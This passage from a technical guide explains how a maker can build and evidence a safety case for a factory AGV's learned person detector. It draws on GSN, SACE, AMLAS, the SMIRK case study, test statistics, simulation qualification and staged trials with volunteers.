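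All of these designs assume that the cart is harmless once it has stopped. Ding and colleagues at Siemens studied a machine that can still be dangerous after it stops, a two-legged Unitree G1 robot that picked up and carried small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre workspace. A light curtain across the open side detected anyone entering, and a safety controller sent a wireless stop command.

In a conventional machine, the last link in this chain is a pair of switches that cut the power. In Siemens's reference design, the switches have a dangerous failure rate of about 1.5 per billion hours, well within the limit for performance level e. A walking robot falls over without power, so the last link has to be its own balancing software. That software runs on an ordinary computer and has no established failure rate, so the researchers could not rate the complete chain, although the curtain and the safety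 controller can reach performance level e.

The balancing software is a shared element like the AGV's brakes, but nobody can yet say how reliable it is. Adding a second curtain, a better scanner or an emergency stop button does not help, because every layer relies on the same software to bring the robot to a standstill and keep it upright. Stopping more abruptly does not help either, since that can topple the robot. If the stop command arrives mid-step, the robot usually has to put its foot down before it can stop.

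The delay also increases the distance needed between the person and the robot. Ding and colleagues estimated a worst-case response of about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of which is the time the robot takes to stop. In that time a person walks 1.76 metres, which is more than the shorter side of the workspace, not counting the robot's own movement.

The researchers tested one part of the stop by cutting the robot's communications in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging, but a robot with a one-in-five chance of falling on each attempt would still pass all twelve about 7 per cent of the time. Until better evidence exists, the researchers suggest limiting the walking speed and providing physical protection against falls, such as enough empty space around the robot that it can't hit anyone if it falls.

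A wheeled cart can have a milder version of the same problem. It may roll if it loses power on a ramp and its brake needs electricity to hold. A tall load may also topple in a hard stop. Before choosing any sensors, the AGV's maker should cut the power at full speed, with the tallest and heaviest permitted loads and on the steepest slope in the building, and see where the cart and its load end up.

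## Building the safety argument from the hazard analysis

A hazard log records what could go wrong and what the maker has done about it, but not why those measures are enough. To build the argument, the maker rewrites each requirement as a claim that could turn out to be false, then supports it with reasons and evidence. For example, the requirement "Detect people in dark overalls" becomes the claim "The detector reports a person in dark overalls on at least 499 approaches in 500", and an inspector can ask to see the tests behind it.

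### Reading Goal Structuring Notation

Readers can easily overlook a missing step in a 50-claim argument written as ordinary prose, so many safety engineers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim goes at the top and branches into narrower claims until every branch ends in evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the elements below. The AGV examples are illustrations.

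| Element | Purpose | Example for the AGV |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that needs support | The AGV does not hit people in the manufacturing cell |
| Strategy | The way a goal divides into narrower goals | Deal with each hazard in the log separately |
| Context | Information that fixes the meaning or limits of a claim | The cell's layout and light levels, and the AGV's speed limit |
| Assumption | A statement that the argument relies on without proving it | Forklift trucks stay out of the cell |
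| Justification | The reason for a choice | Each hazard has different causes, so each needs its own evidence |
| Solution | The evidence that ends a branch | Report on braking tests with a full load |

The strategy in this example works only if the log is complete. If the log omits kneeling workers, the maker could support every goal in the tree and the AGV could still injure a kneeling worker. In GSN, a small black square called an assurance claim point marks such a weak point, where a separate argument for confidence is attached. The AGV's maker would put one beside the hazard log and argue separately that the right people took part in the analysis and looked for gaps.

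Researchers at the University of York publish GSN patterns, which are ready-made trees with blanks for the details of a particular system. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument from another safety case can be dangerous if the argument does not suit the new system. A pattern reduces this danger because it keeps the general structure and leaves out the details of any one application. Even so, a maker could fill in every blank and still cite evidence that has little to do with the cart.

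### One hazard from the log to the evidence

Suppose a worker on the night shift leans over a workbench into a dim aisle as the AGV approaches. The bench hides the worker's legs from the scanner near the floor, so the maker wants to rely on the camera detector. The maker first has to decide how often the detector may miss someone. The counts and miss rates that follow are illustrative.

The maker allows this hazard to cause at most one accident per cart in a million years, the stricter target in Chambers's worksheet. People lean into the cart's path at this bench 50 times a year, so with no other protection, the detector could miss only one person in 50 million. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the maker would need about 150 million test approaches without a miss, which is impossible. The maker therefore has to change the design before continuing the safety argument.

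The employer moves the bench back, and the team estimates that someone will now lean into the path once every two years. The maker also adds a second scanner at chest height. Tests show that it misses one in 1,000 of these people, because they bend below its beam. Both scanners would then miss someone about once in 2,000 years. To meet the target, the detector can miss at most one in 500 of those people. About 1,500 test approaches without a miss would support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, and a team could stage them in a few weeks.

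| Step | Entry for the AGV |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The cart moves towards a worker who is leaning into a dim aisle |
| Requirement on the cart | The cart stops before it touches anyone in the aisle |
| Requirement on the detector | It reports the worker at 5 metres or more on at least 499 approaches in 500, in the site's darkest overalls, at light levels down to 50 lux, in postures that both scanners miss |
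| Claim | The detector meets this requirement in this aisle |
| Evidence needed | 1,500 staged approaches without a miss, light readings from the aisle, and reasons for the choice of postures |
| Defeater | A lamp fails and the light falls to 20 lux, a level at which nobody has tested the detector |

The 5-metre figure comes from the hazard log. The earlier stopping calculation for a cart with a slower detector gave 4.21 metres, so 5 metres leaves 0.79 metres for a person's reach. The maker has to check that this is enough under ISO 13855.

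The last row is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt the claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a report that the detector missed someone in the aisle last week. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the claim without showing that it is false. The failed lamp is undercutting because the detector might still work at 20 lux.

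The maker could answer this defeater by fitting a light sensor that stops the cart when the aisle is too dark. The argument then needs a new claim, that the sensor works, and evidence for it.

Another defeater for the calculation is that all three sensors are mounted on the same cart, so a stack of pallets could hide the worker from all of them until it is too late to stop. If that led to a collision once in 100 years, the collision rate would be 10,000 times the target, however good the detector was. The maker could program the cart to slow down wherever it cannot see far enough ahead to stop.

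### SACE for the whole machine

A safety case has to cover the whole machine, not just one hazard. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into eight stages, each ending with a GSN pattern for the maker to fill in.

| Stage | What the maker does | Example for the AGV |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Defines what the machine does by itself, its surroundings and its scenarios | Records the light level in each aisle, not just "indoor lighting" |
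| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Combines a scenario, the state of the surroundings and a decision by the machine | The cart is following its route, a worker leans into the aisle, and the cart keeps its speed |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Sets requirements for the behaviour of the whole machine | The cart stops before it touches anyone |
| 4. Safety requirements | Divides those requirements among the parts without losing their purpose | The detector has to report the worker at 5 metres |
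| 5. Design | Justifies choices such as different kinds of sensor | A chest-height scanner covers postures that the floor-level scanner misses |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Looks for dangers that the chosen design creates | The new scanner's bracket blocks part of the camera's view |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Ensures that the machine recognises its limits and stays safe beyond them | The cart stops when a lamp fails |
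| 8. Verification | Shows by testing, simulation or mathematical proof that the machine meets each requirement | Testers stage approaches at 50 lux |

In stage 2, the team compares what is in front of the machine with what the machine believes is there, then considers each decision it could make. If the AGV wrongly believes the aisle is clear and carries on, it hits the worker. It also hits the worker, though less hard, if it detects them correctly but only slows down. Hawkins and colleagues leave the machine's belief out of the final scenario because a false belief is only one possible cause of the collision. The resulting requirement to stop applies whether the fault lies in the detector or in the software that acts on its output.

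Stage 7 deals with the failed lamp. A light sensor is never perfectly accurate, so the maker might set the cart to stop at 60 lux even though it was tested down to 50. The cart also passes between bright and dark patches, and without a minimum waiting time it might stop and start at every lamp. Calling a human supervisor is a poor substitute for an automatic stop. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that drivers can take about 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. The cart would travel more than 50 metres in that time at its normal speed.

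SACE has 31 activities, each with documents to write, which is a lot for a company that makes one type of cart. The maker could reasonably combine many of the documents for a single cell. It should be more reluctant to shorten stage 7, because the employer can change the lamps, the floor or the uniforms without consulting anyone. SACE covers only one machine, so the maker has to analyse separately how several carts might block or confuse one another. It also covers only work done before the machine enters service, and only the hazards that autonomy creates, so ordinary hazards such as trapped fingers and electric shock remain part of the usual safety process.

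### AMLAS for the learned component

SACE stops at the requirements for the detector. A companion method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), covers the detector itself in six stages:

1. Scoping: the maker records what the detector does in the cart and which of the cart's safety requirements depend on it. At this point the requirement would be the same for any technology, namely to report a worker in time for the cart to stop.
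2. Requirements: the maker turns this into limits that a model can meet or fail. A performance limit might be one miss in 500 approaches. A robustness requirement might be that the same limit holds in every listed posture and at every light level from 50 lux upwards.
3. Data: the maker specifies the images it needs and collects three separate sets, one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one for independent verification.
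4. Learning: the developers train several candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and select one. They may have to choose between a model that misses fewer people and one that stops the cart less often for shadows.
5. Verification: people who did not develop the model test it on images that the developers have never used, including many from difficult conditions.
6. Deployment: the maker installs the model on the cart's own computer and repeats the tests, because a small computer may need a compressed version that is less accurate. It also plans how to check the assumptions once the cart is in use.

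Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. The detector must detect a sign in 95 per cent of video frames within 80 metres, keep false reports to less than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then combine these requirements into one limit, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision is a standard score for object detectors that reflects missed objects, false reports and position errors.

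The example shows how to trace a number back to a hazard, but the AGV's maker should not copy its units. If the 95 per cent is an average over all frames, a detector could meet it while missing one sign in 20 completely. The AGV's equivalent would be a worker whom the system never detects. A limit on false reports per frame is also less strict than it sounds. If the AGV's camera takes ten images a second, a false report in 1 per cent of them amounts to 360 an hour. The maker should therefore count missed people per approach and needless stops per shift, and set a separate limit for each, because a combined score can improve when the model makes fewer false reports, even if it misses more people.

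Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to define precise measures for such requirements, or how to justify the data from a safety point of view. The AMLAS argument has a place for a figure such as one in 500, but the maker still has to derive that figure from the hazard.

### How the BIG argument joins the two methods

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of Habli and colleagues connects the two methods in one safety case. An ethical argument is at the top, supported by a system argument based on SACE, which is supported in turn by a model argument based on AMLAS. The scoping stage of AMLAS links the system to the model. For the AGV, the top claim of the AMLAS argument is that, in the defined environment, the detector's model meets the safety requirements allocated to it through SACE.

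Habli and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to recommend drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 35 per cent of cases, the model recommended a sudden large change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, whereas doctors had made such changes in 3 per cent of the same cases. After the researchers identified this as a hazard and penalised it in training, the rate fell to 8 per cent. This shows that a hazard analysis can change how developers train a model, although the new rate was still more than twice the doctors' and does not show that the model was safe to use. The AGV's developers could similarly penalise their model more heavily for missing a person at 5 metres than at 30 metres.

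The ethical argument covers who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. It includes a claim that no group bears risk without benefiting, which could be hard to support for the AGV. The owner gets cheaper transport, while a contract cleaner on the night shift may gain nothing and work closest to the AGV in the worst light. Privacy can also conflict with safety, because recorded images help the maker investigate why the AGV failed to detect a person but also show the employer what its staff were doing. For a simple AGV, a page on these questions is probably enough, as long as someone has consulted the cleaners.

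### Other ways to structure the case

York's methods divide the argument by hazard and component. The ExamAI proposal by Adler and Klaes instead uses two claims, that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable and that the failure rate meets a target. The maker can combine the approaches by putting both ExamAI claims under the AMLAS goal for the detector.

Suppose the detector misses one person in 500, which meets the target, and another £5,000 of night-time images would reduce the miss rate to one in 800. The maker should probably buy the images, because meeting the target does not show that further improvement is impracticable. If the next £5,000 would reduce the rate only to one in 810, the maker can stop and record why.

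The Adelard templates, produced for the British defence laboratory Dstl, cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor and later changes to the system. They use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which resembles GSN but gives more prominence to the reasoning that connects a claim to its support. Each step has a side claim that explains why the step is valid. For example, the AGV's maker might replace the claim "the cart is safe near people" with "the cart meets the requirements in the hazard log". The side claim would be that those requirements are well defined, complete and valid. A reviewer who knows that people kneel in front of the cart could challenge that side claim.

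Bloomfield and colleagues intend the templates to support the author's own thinking, not as forms to complete. They tested them at two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters. A small company could adopt this kind of review more easily than the rest of the method. The AGV's maker could give three people an afternoon to attack the argument, then add a claim or some evidence for every objection that proves valid. The method does not produce a reliable overall figure for confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating such figures as a research topic.

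*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and identifies three recurring weaknesses. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without showing that the baseline was safe. Many did not specify how independent, recent or repeatable their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release.

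Lee and colleagues respond with templates in which the author has to state any comparison or threshold, the quality of the evidence and the changes that would require a new check. For the AGV, a claim in this style might be: "Model version 3.2 misses no more than one person in 500 in this cell, at 50 lux or more. A new camera, lamp type, uniform or model version requires new tests." Listing the changes is useful because people might not otherwise connect an order for new uniforms with the safety case.

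Much of the paper is about generative AI, whose abilities developers may discover only after training. This matters less for a frozen person detector, whose abilities don't change in use. The warning about models that a supplier updates without notice does apply, and the AGV's maker should forbid such updates in its contract. Lee and colleagues also list argument by similarity among the types in use, which concludes that a system is safe because it resembles another safe system. The AGV's maker should be wary of this, since a detector that worked in a bright warehouse may fail in a dim aisle at another site.

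### Arguing that the risk is low enough

All of these methods need a definition of acceptable risk, but none supplies one. Hawkins and colleagues explicitly leave "sufficiently safe" for the user to define. No standard sets an acceptable rate for the AGV failing to detect people, so the maker has to propose a figure and defend it.

Comparing the machine with a human driver is an obvious starting point, since many factories already use small tractors with drivers, but people disagree on which kind of driver to use. Hawkins and colleagues describe a Law Commission consultation on self-driving cars that offered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, and a driver who is safer than average. None won majority support.

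There is also little data. If a factory's tractors have injured one person in five years, the true rate could plausibly be anything from one injury in 200 years to slightly more than one a year. A maker could claim to match almost any figure in that range. Data from many factories would narrow the range, but those sites would have different layouts, speeds and habits. And if the drivers were badly trained, matching their injury rate would prove very little.

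An average can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose that over some period human drivers would cause eight injuries on the day shift and two on the night shift, while the AGV would cause one by day and five by night. The total falls from ten to six, but night-shift injuries more than double. Hawkins and colleagues describe an alternative that judges performance in specific scenarios, which would expose this problem. The AGV's maker could compare it with a human driver separately in the dim aisle, at the loading bay and during the restart after a stop.

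Some engineers avoid the human comparison by starting from the lowest natural death rate in the population and allowing a machine to increase it only slightly. This gives a target even for jobs no driver has done. But the target is so low that a learned component may be unable to meet it alone, as the bench example showed.

For the AGV, the most defensible argument probably combines a target with a record of the further measures the maker considered. It should explain where the target came from and who agreed to it. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people who bear it, so the night shift's safety representative should be among those consulted. A per-cart target can also understate the danger to a worker, who may share the aisle with 20 carts.

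The maker should test how far the conclusion depends on its estimates. If people lean into the aisle five times a year instead of once every two years, the accident rate becomes ten times the target. An argument that fails so easily needs better counts or more protection. Finally, the maker lists each further measure it rejected, with the cost and the likely benefit. If the list includes a £400 lamp that would brighten the aisle, the owner will struggle to show that leaving it out was reasonable, even if the calculated rate is one accident in a million years.

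### From regulators' expectations to claims

Machinery regulators do not ask for a GSN diagram, so the maker has to connect its claims to the documents they do ask for. The table links the claims for the AGV to the contents of the EU technical file. A British file can follow the same structure.

| Expectation | Claim | Evidence | Part of the technical file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessed | The team has found the hazards of this cart in its intended surroundings, including those from the detector | Hazard log, operating conditions, and the roles of the people who took part | Risk assessment |
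| Risk reduced as far as practicable | The remaining risk meets the target, and the cost of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate | Reasons for the target, and rejected measures with their costs | Protective measures and remaining risks |
| Control system reliable | The cart stops for people, even after a foreseeable fault | Performance level calculations for the scanners and brakes, detector tests, and tests with deliberate faults | Standards used, test results, and the account of data, development and validation |
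| Foreseeable misuse covered | The cart stays safe if people ride on it, overload it or restart it without looking | Observations of how staff use present equipment, and tests of the overload sensor and restart control | Risk assessment and protective measures |
| Cyber threats covered | An intruder cannot cause a collision by changing the map, speed limit or model | Attempted break-ins by a security tester, and proof that the scanners still stop the cart during an attack | Risk assessment, protective measures and test results |
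| Information for users | The employer knows the detector's limits and can keep the site within them | Instructions that staff at a real site have tried to follow, including the 50 lux limit | Instructions, and the description of capabilities and limitations |
| Monitoring | Someone will notice if an assumption stops being true, and can withdraw the cart | Monitoring plan with named people, warning levels and the power to stop the fleet | No dedicated part yet; the plan can accompany the account of validation |

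A maker that follows York's methods needs to pay particular attention to the rows on misuse, cyber threats and information for users. Even with an excellent safety argument for its detector, a cart could still injure someone who climbs on for a ride, and evidence about that risk has to come from the ordinary risk assessment.

The same evidence can support several rows. The light readings from the dim aisle belong with the detector tests, but they also justify the 50 lux limit in the instructions and the warning level in the monitoring plan. If the maker numbers its claims and puts the matching numbers on the documents in the file, an assessor who has never seen GSN can still follow the argument from the hazard to the test report.

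## Gathering evidence that the learned component is safe enough

The claim about the dim aisle needs 1,500 staged approaches without a miss. Those approaches are weak evidence if the developers trained the detector on the wrong images, or if the testers repeat one easy approach 1,500 times. The AGV's maker therefore has to collect evidence throughout development, starting with the data and ending with supervised trials on the factory floor.

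### Data requirements

The training images replace a written specification, so Paterson and colleagues set requirements for the data. Safety engineers usually check the data for four properties. The AGV requirements are illustrative.

| Property | Meaning | Requirement for the AGV |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The images resemble what the machine will see | The AGV's own type of camera took them, at its mounting height, in this cell or one like it |
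| Complete | The images cover the whole range of operating conditions | Every posture in the hazard log appears at each light level down to 50 lux |
| Balanced | Rare but important cases are numerous enough to influence training | At least 2,000 separate scenes contain a kneeling, bending or lying person |
| Accurate | The labels are correct | Each label box contains the whole person, including any part that a pallet hides |

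BSI published a worked example of such requirements in January 2025. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applied the road-vehicle specification to a stop-sign detector with the same safety limits as the one Paterson and colleagues describe. To set the limit on missed signs, engineers start with the number of misses they would accept per 1,000 miles and divide it by the number of stop signs in that distance. This gives an acceptable chance of missing any one sign, which they convert into a limit per video frame using the camera's frame rate and the vehicle's braking distance.

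The detector was meant for British roads, but its roughly 52,000 images, covering 43 types of sign, came from Germany.

| Requirement | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent the vehicle's camera | A different camera took them | Accept them, because the resolution was identical and the performance comparable |
| All signs occur on British roads | Some were specific to Germany | Remove them |
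| Each type of sign is equally common | Wildlife warnings were rare and speed limits too common | Merge the wildlife warnings into one class and leave out some speed limit signs |
| Every viable combination of conditions appears | Heavy rain was rare | Add synthetic images, using mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare |

Some of these remedies only partly fix the problems in the data. Removing German signs does not add the British signs that are missing from German roads. Merging the wildlife warnings into one class meets the balance requirement, but the detector no longer distinguishes between them, which is harmless only if the vehicle responds to all of them in the same way. If the AGV's maker merged "kneeling" and "standing" into one class, the data would look balanced but still contain too few kneeling workers.

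The last requirement probably cannot be met. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 across 43 signs, so 52,000 images could not include one of each. Some combinations will never occur, but the AGV's maker would have the same problem with clothing, posture, lighting and background. A more realistic requirement is to cover every pair of conditions, plus the larger combinations identified as dangerous in the hazard analysis, such as dark overalls, a bent posture and a dim aisle.

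### Training records

A training record lets an assessor check which images were used to train each version of the model, and so whether later tests used images the developers had already seen, but it cannot prove that a detector is safe. Hawkins's developers started from a network that had worked in an autonomous truck, trained many candidate models and chose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false reports. Their log records each decision and the reason for it.

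One of those decisions is the threshold for responding to a possible person. The detector gives each possible person a confidence score, and the machine responds only to scores above the threshold. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. Its developers set the threshold at 0.448 to keep false reports below one in 1,000 images. A lower threshold would have found more people but caused more needless braking. For the AGV, the production manager who dislikes needless stops should not choose the threshold alone, and the log should name whoever chose it.

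### Tests on held-back images: the SMIRK safety case

SMIRK brakes a car when its radar reports an object on a collision course and a learned detector identifies the object as a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues published its code and a complete safety case for the learned component, following the AMLAS stages. Although they kept the operating conditions very simple, with at most one pedestrian on a rural road in clear daylight, the case needed 34 items of evidence.

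The data came from 4,928 simulated scenarios, in which eight human figures walked or ran at different speeds, angles and distances. The developers put different figures in each data set, so the final test used figures absent from the development data. They also kept images from the same video together when they divided the development data for training and tuning. Neighbouring images are almost identical, so one would be too easy a test for a model trained on the other. Engineers from a separate company ran the final test, on 208,884 images.

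SMIRK also has an anomaly detector, which rejects objects unlike the training data so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. The results show that this protection has drawbacks.

| Measure | Person detector alone | With the anomaly detector | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | 0.18% of images | 3.2% of images | 7% |
| False reports within 80 metres | 0.21% of images | 0.015% of images | 0.1% |
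| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but the result in the last row meets only the looser of two figures in their paper. An assessor should look for such mismatches between a requirement and the test that supposedly confirms it.

The averages also hide a larger problem. The anomaly detector added 2,762 missed detections, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the only adult man in the final test, a construction worker. The training data contained no construction workers. If each pedestrian appeared in about a third of the close-range images, the complete component missed him in roughly 8 per cent of his images, which is over the limit. Borg and colleagues report results for men, women and children, and examine the children closely, but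 do not comment on the worker. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it ignores it permanently, so a single wrong rejection could prevent the car from braking for that person at all. The AGV's maker should therefore report results separately for each kind of work clothing, and check how many people, as well as false alarms, any added filter removes.

The complete component also missed pedestrians more often when they were partly outside the image, in 22 per cent of 1,031 such images. A worker who steps out from behind racking first appears at the edge of the AGV's camera image, when the AGV has the least time to stop.

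The 7 per cent limit is far too loose for the AGV, and Borg and colleagues adapted it from earlier research instead of deriving it from an acceptable number of accidents. SMIRK is valuable because anyone can inspect it and find such weaknesses. *PCICF* (2025) extended SMIRK's scenarios to groups of up to three pedestrians, because single pedestrians did not represent city crossings well enough. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) still lists SMIRK among the few learned driving components with an applied safety case.

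### How many tests without a miss are enough

The calculation behind the 1,500 approaches assumes that the detector misses a person with probability *p* on each approach and that the approaches are independent. The chance of *n* approaches without a miss is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

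| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|
| At most one miss in 100 (a PFD of 0.01) | 299 trials |
| At most one miss in 500 | 1,497 trials |
| At most one miss in 1,000 (a PFD of 0.001) | 2,995 trials |
| At most one dangerous failure in a million hours | About 3 million hours |

A vehicle that runs 4,000 hours a year would need 750 years to accumulate the hours in the last row. A fleet of 100 would need seven and a half years, and the model and operating conditions would have to stay the same throughout. The AGV's maker therefore cannot demonstrate performance level d by driving the cart. It needs component data to assess hardware failures and staged encounters to test how often the system misses people.

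A good detector can also easily fail a test that allows no misses. One that misses one person in 1,000, half the rate the AGV can tolerate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 1,500 approaches without a miss. The maker could plan from the start for about 2,400 approaches and allow one miss, which supports the same limit. It must not keep retraining the model and restarting the count until a run succeeds. A detector that misses exactly one person in 500 has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, and so a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

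Video produces many images, but those from a single approach show the same worker against the same background, so their errors are not independent. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of images per approach and *r* is the correlation between their errors. At ten images a second, 30 five-second approaches would produce 1,500 images, or 50 per approach. With a correlation of 0.8, these are worth about 37 independent images, enough to support a limit of only one miss in 13. Similarly, SMIRK's 208,884 test images came from fewer than 1,900 scenarios and only three human figures.

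Approaches can also depend on one another. If the same two technicians stage all 1,500, the test provides little evidence about people of other heights and builds. An approach by a new person usually adds more information than another by someone already tested.

### Matching the tests to real use

A measured miss rate applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. For example, a detector might miss one person in 10,000 by day and one in 50 at night. If 5 per cent of the test approaches take place at night, the measured rate is about one miss in 900. If 40 per cent of real encounters happen at night, the true rate is about one in 120, more than seven times the measured rate, even though every test result was correct.

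Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to avoid this error. Engineers divide the operating conditions into situations, such as "dry, calm, daytime", and record successes and failures separately for each one. They then combine the records according to how often each situation occurs in use. For a pass-or-fail test with *n* results, the uncertainty of each record is 2/(*n* + 2). After 1,998 daytime approaches the uncertainty is 0.001, but after 18 at night it is 0.1. The separate figures show that more tests are needed at night, which a single average would hide.

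The number of situations grows quickly as conditions are added. Three conditions with two values each make eight situations, and demonstrating no more than one miss in 500 in each would take about 12,000 clean approaches in total. The AGV's maker can reduce that number by removing situations, for instance by fitting brighter lamps so that day and night look the same to the camera. The method also assumes that the failure rate stays roughly constant within each situation. Herd and colleagues tested it on artificial data and on a detector trained on road images, one component at a time, so its use for a whole machine is unproven.

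The need to match real use differs between data sets. Hawkins explains that developers balance the training images so that the model learns rare cases, but should not balance the final test images in the same way. Hawkins's testers added images from extreme conditions to expose weaknesses. The AGV's maker can do the same, provided it weights the results by how often each condition occurs in real use before calculating an overall rate.

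### Testing in simulation

In a simulator, the maker can test a near miss thousands of times without putting anyone in front of the cart. Hodge and colleagues cite research in which even a crude, low-cost simulator exposed faults in a robot's navigation software. Engineers can investigate the failures they see in simulation, but a pass is weaker evidence because the simulated workers may be easier to detect than real ones.

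SMIRK illustrates both uses. Its testers identified 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle, and selected 25 scenarios that together covered every pair of values. The car started to brake in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian twice. In one collision, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car barely slowed before impact. The detector had spotted the pedestrian at the first opportunity, so better training would not have helped. The test still passed because the criterion was that the car brakes. For the AGV, the criterion should be that the cart stops before contact.

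The simulator also contained only the objects its programmers had put there. Borg and colleagues warn that this especially limits tests for false alarms, since real roads contain many things nobody thought to add. They also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature, which may have made detection more uniform than in reality.

Testers can also simulate conditions one image at a time. Hawkins's testers added artificial haze to pictures of stop signs and found that the chosen model met its accuracy limit up to a haze level of 0.5. The aim was to show that the detector copes with fog at least as well as a competent driver. Showing this would require converting 0.5 into a visibility distance and testing drivers in the same conditions. An operator would also need that conversion to tell from the number when to take the vehicle off the road.

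Vehicle regulators now expect makers to show that their simulators are credible, and a new international document sets out how to assess them. ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506 on 7 October 2026, and the organisations behind it announced it in November. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it assesses a virtual test environment at three levels:

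- its performance, for example whether a simulated stop matches the same stop on a test track;
- the process by which engineers developed it;
- the way testers use it.

*Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification* describes research funded by Transport Canada that compared simulated results with physical tests at Transport Canada's vehicle test centre. The researchers used the findings to develop a qualification procedure. The procedure covers both open-loop tests, in which the system responds to a fixed sequence of inputs, and closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions change what happens next.

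A qualified simulator can support an application under UN Regulation 185, but does not replace the regulation's own requirements. ISO also excludes from the scope the validation of individual models, such as a simulated camera, and the performance of the driving system itself. For a person detector, the exclusion of individual models matters more, because a simulator might reproduce the AGV's braking perfectly and still render dark overalls too brightly.

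ISO wrote the document for road vehicles, although Highways News reports that its principles can apply to other forms of transport. The AGV's maker could use the same method on a small scale by repeating 50 real approaches in the simulator and comparing the real and simulated distances at which the detector first reports the worker. If the real distance averages 6 metres and the simulated distance averages 8, the simulator makes detection too easy, and the maker should not count simulated passes towards the safety claim.

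### Testing person detection on the machine

Testers normally begin with test pieces, objects of standard size and surface that they place in the machine's path. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) compares the main standards. IEC 61496-3, for laser scanners and similar devices, uses cylinders and cones that represent whole bodies or parts such as lower limbs. Testers cover them in three materials: a black one that reflects 1.8 per cent of the light, like black corduroy trousers; a white one that reflects 80 to 90 per cent; and a retro-reflective one that sends light straight back to the sensor. The standing and lying cylinders in ISO 3691-4 reflect 2 to 6 per cent. ISO 16001, for earth-moving machinery, has test pieces for cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors.

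These objects represent a limited group of people. Memmesheimer and colleagues note that the industrial standards assume healthy working adults who know the risks of their workplace, and consider harm to one person at a time. Children, older people and groups are largely missing. A few documents go further; IEC TS 62998-1, for example, includes information about children. The AGV will rarely meet a child, but it may well meet a visiting lorry driver who has had no safety briefing, or two people carrying a panel that hides them both from the waist up.

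The range of postures is just as narrow. A cylinder can represent someone standing or lying down, but not a worker who kneels by the bumper, bends over a pallet or leans across a bench. SMIRK's requirements covered only upright pedestrians. The AGV's maker therefore needs tests with real people as well as the standard test pieces required for compliance.

Those tests can be dangerous, because the bench claim concerns postures that both scanners miss. The detector has to report the worker at 5 metres or more, so the testers can fit a separate trip switch that starts braking the cart 4 metres from the volunteer on every run, whether or not the detector has reacted. At 1.5 metres per second the cart needs 1.35 metres to stop, so it never comes within 2.5 metres of the volunteer. A dummy can replace the volunteer in a few full braking tests, but the maker must check that the camera recognises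 the dummy as a person.

Ten volunteers in five postures, at five positions and under six combinations of lighting and background, make 1,500 approaches with no exact repeats. At 100 a day, the tests take three working weeks. The test report should record the model version, light readings, clothing and distance of first detection, not just whether the cart passed. Memmesheimer and colleagues used pass or fail criteria in their safety tests of three robots in a library, a park and a pedestrian underpass. They acknowledge that they did not systematically record the software versions, so nobody can reproduce the tests exactly. This omission is serious for a learned component because the next version may behave differently.

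### Supervised trials

A trial during normal production exposes the detector to conditions the maker may not have thought to stage, such as dropped packaging, steam, new uniforms and people who don't know they are part of a test. It is safest to begin in shadow mode, in which the detector runs and the maker records its output, but only the conventional scanners can stop the cart. Herd and colleagues see this as a way to gather field evidence without putting anyone at risk. For the AGV, that is true only while the scanners are adequate by themselves, so the maker should keep people away from the bench during the trial or have an attendant walk beside the cart.

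Someone also has to establish when a person was really there. The scanners cannot be used to establish this for the bench, because the camera is meant to find people they miss. The maker could mount a second camera overhead and pay someone to review a sample of its recordings.

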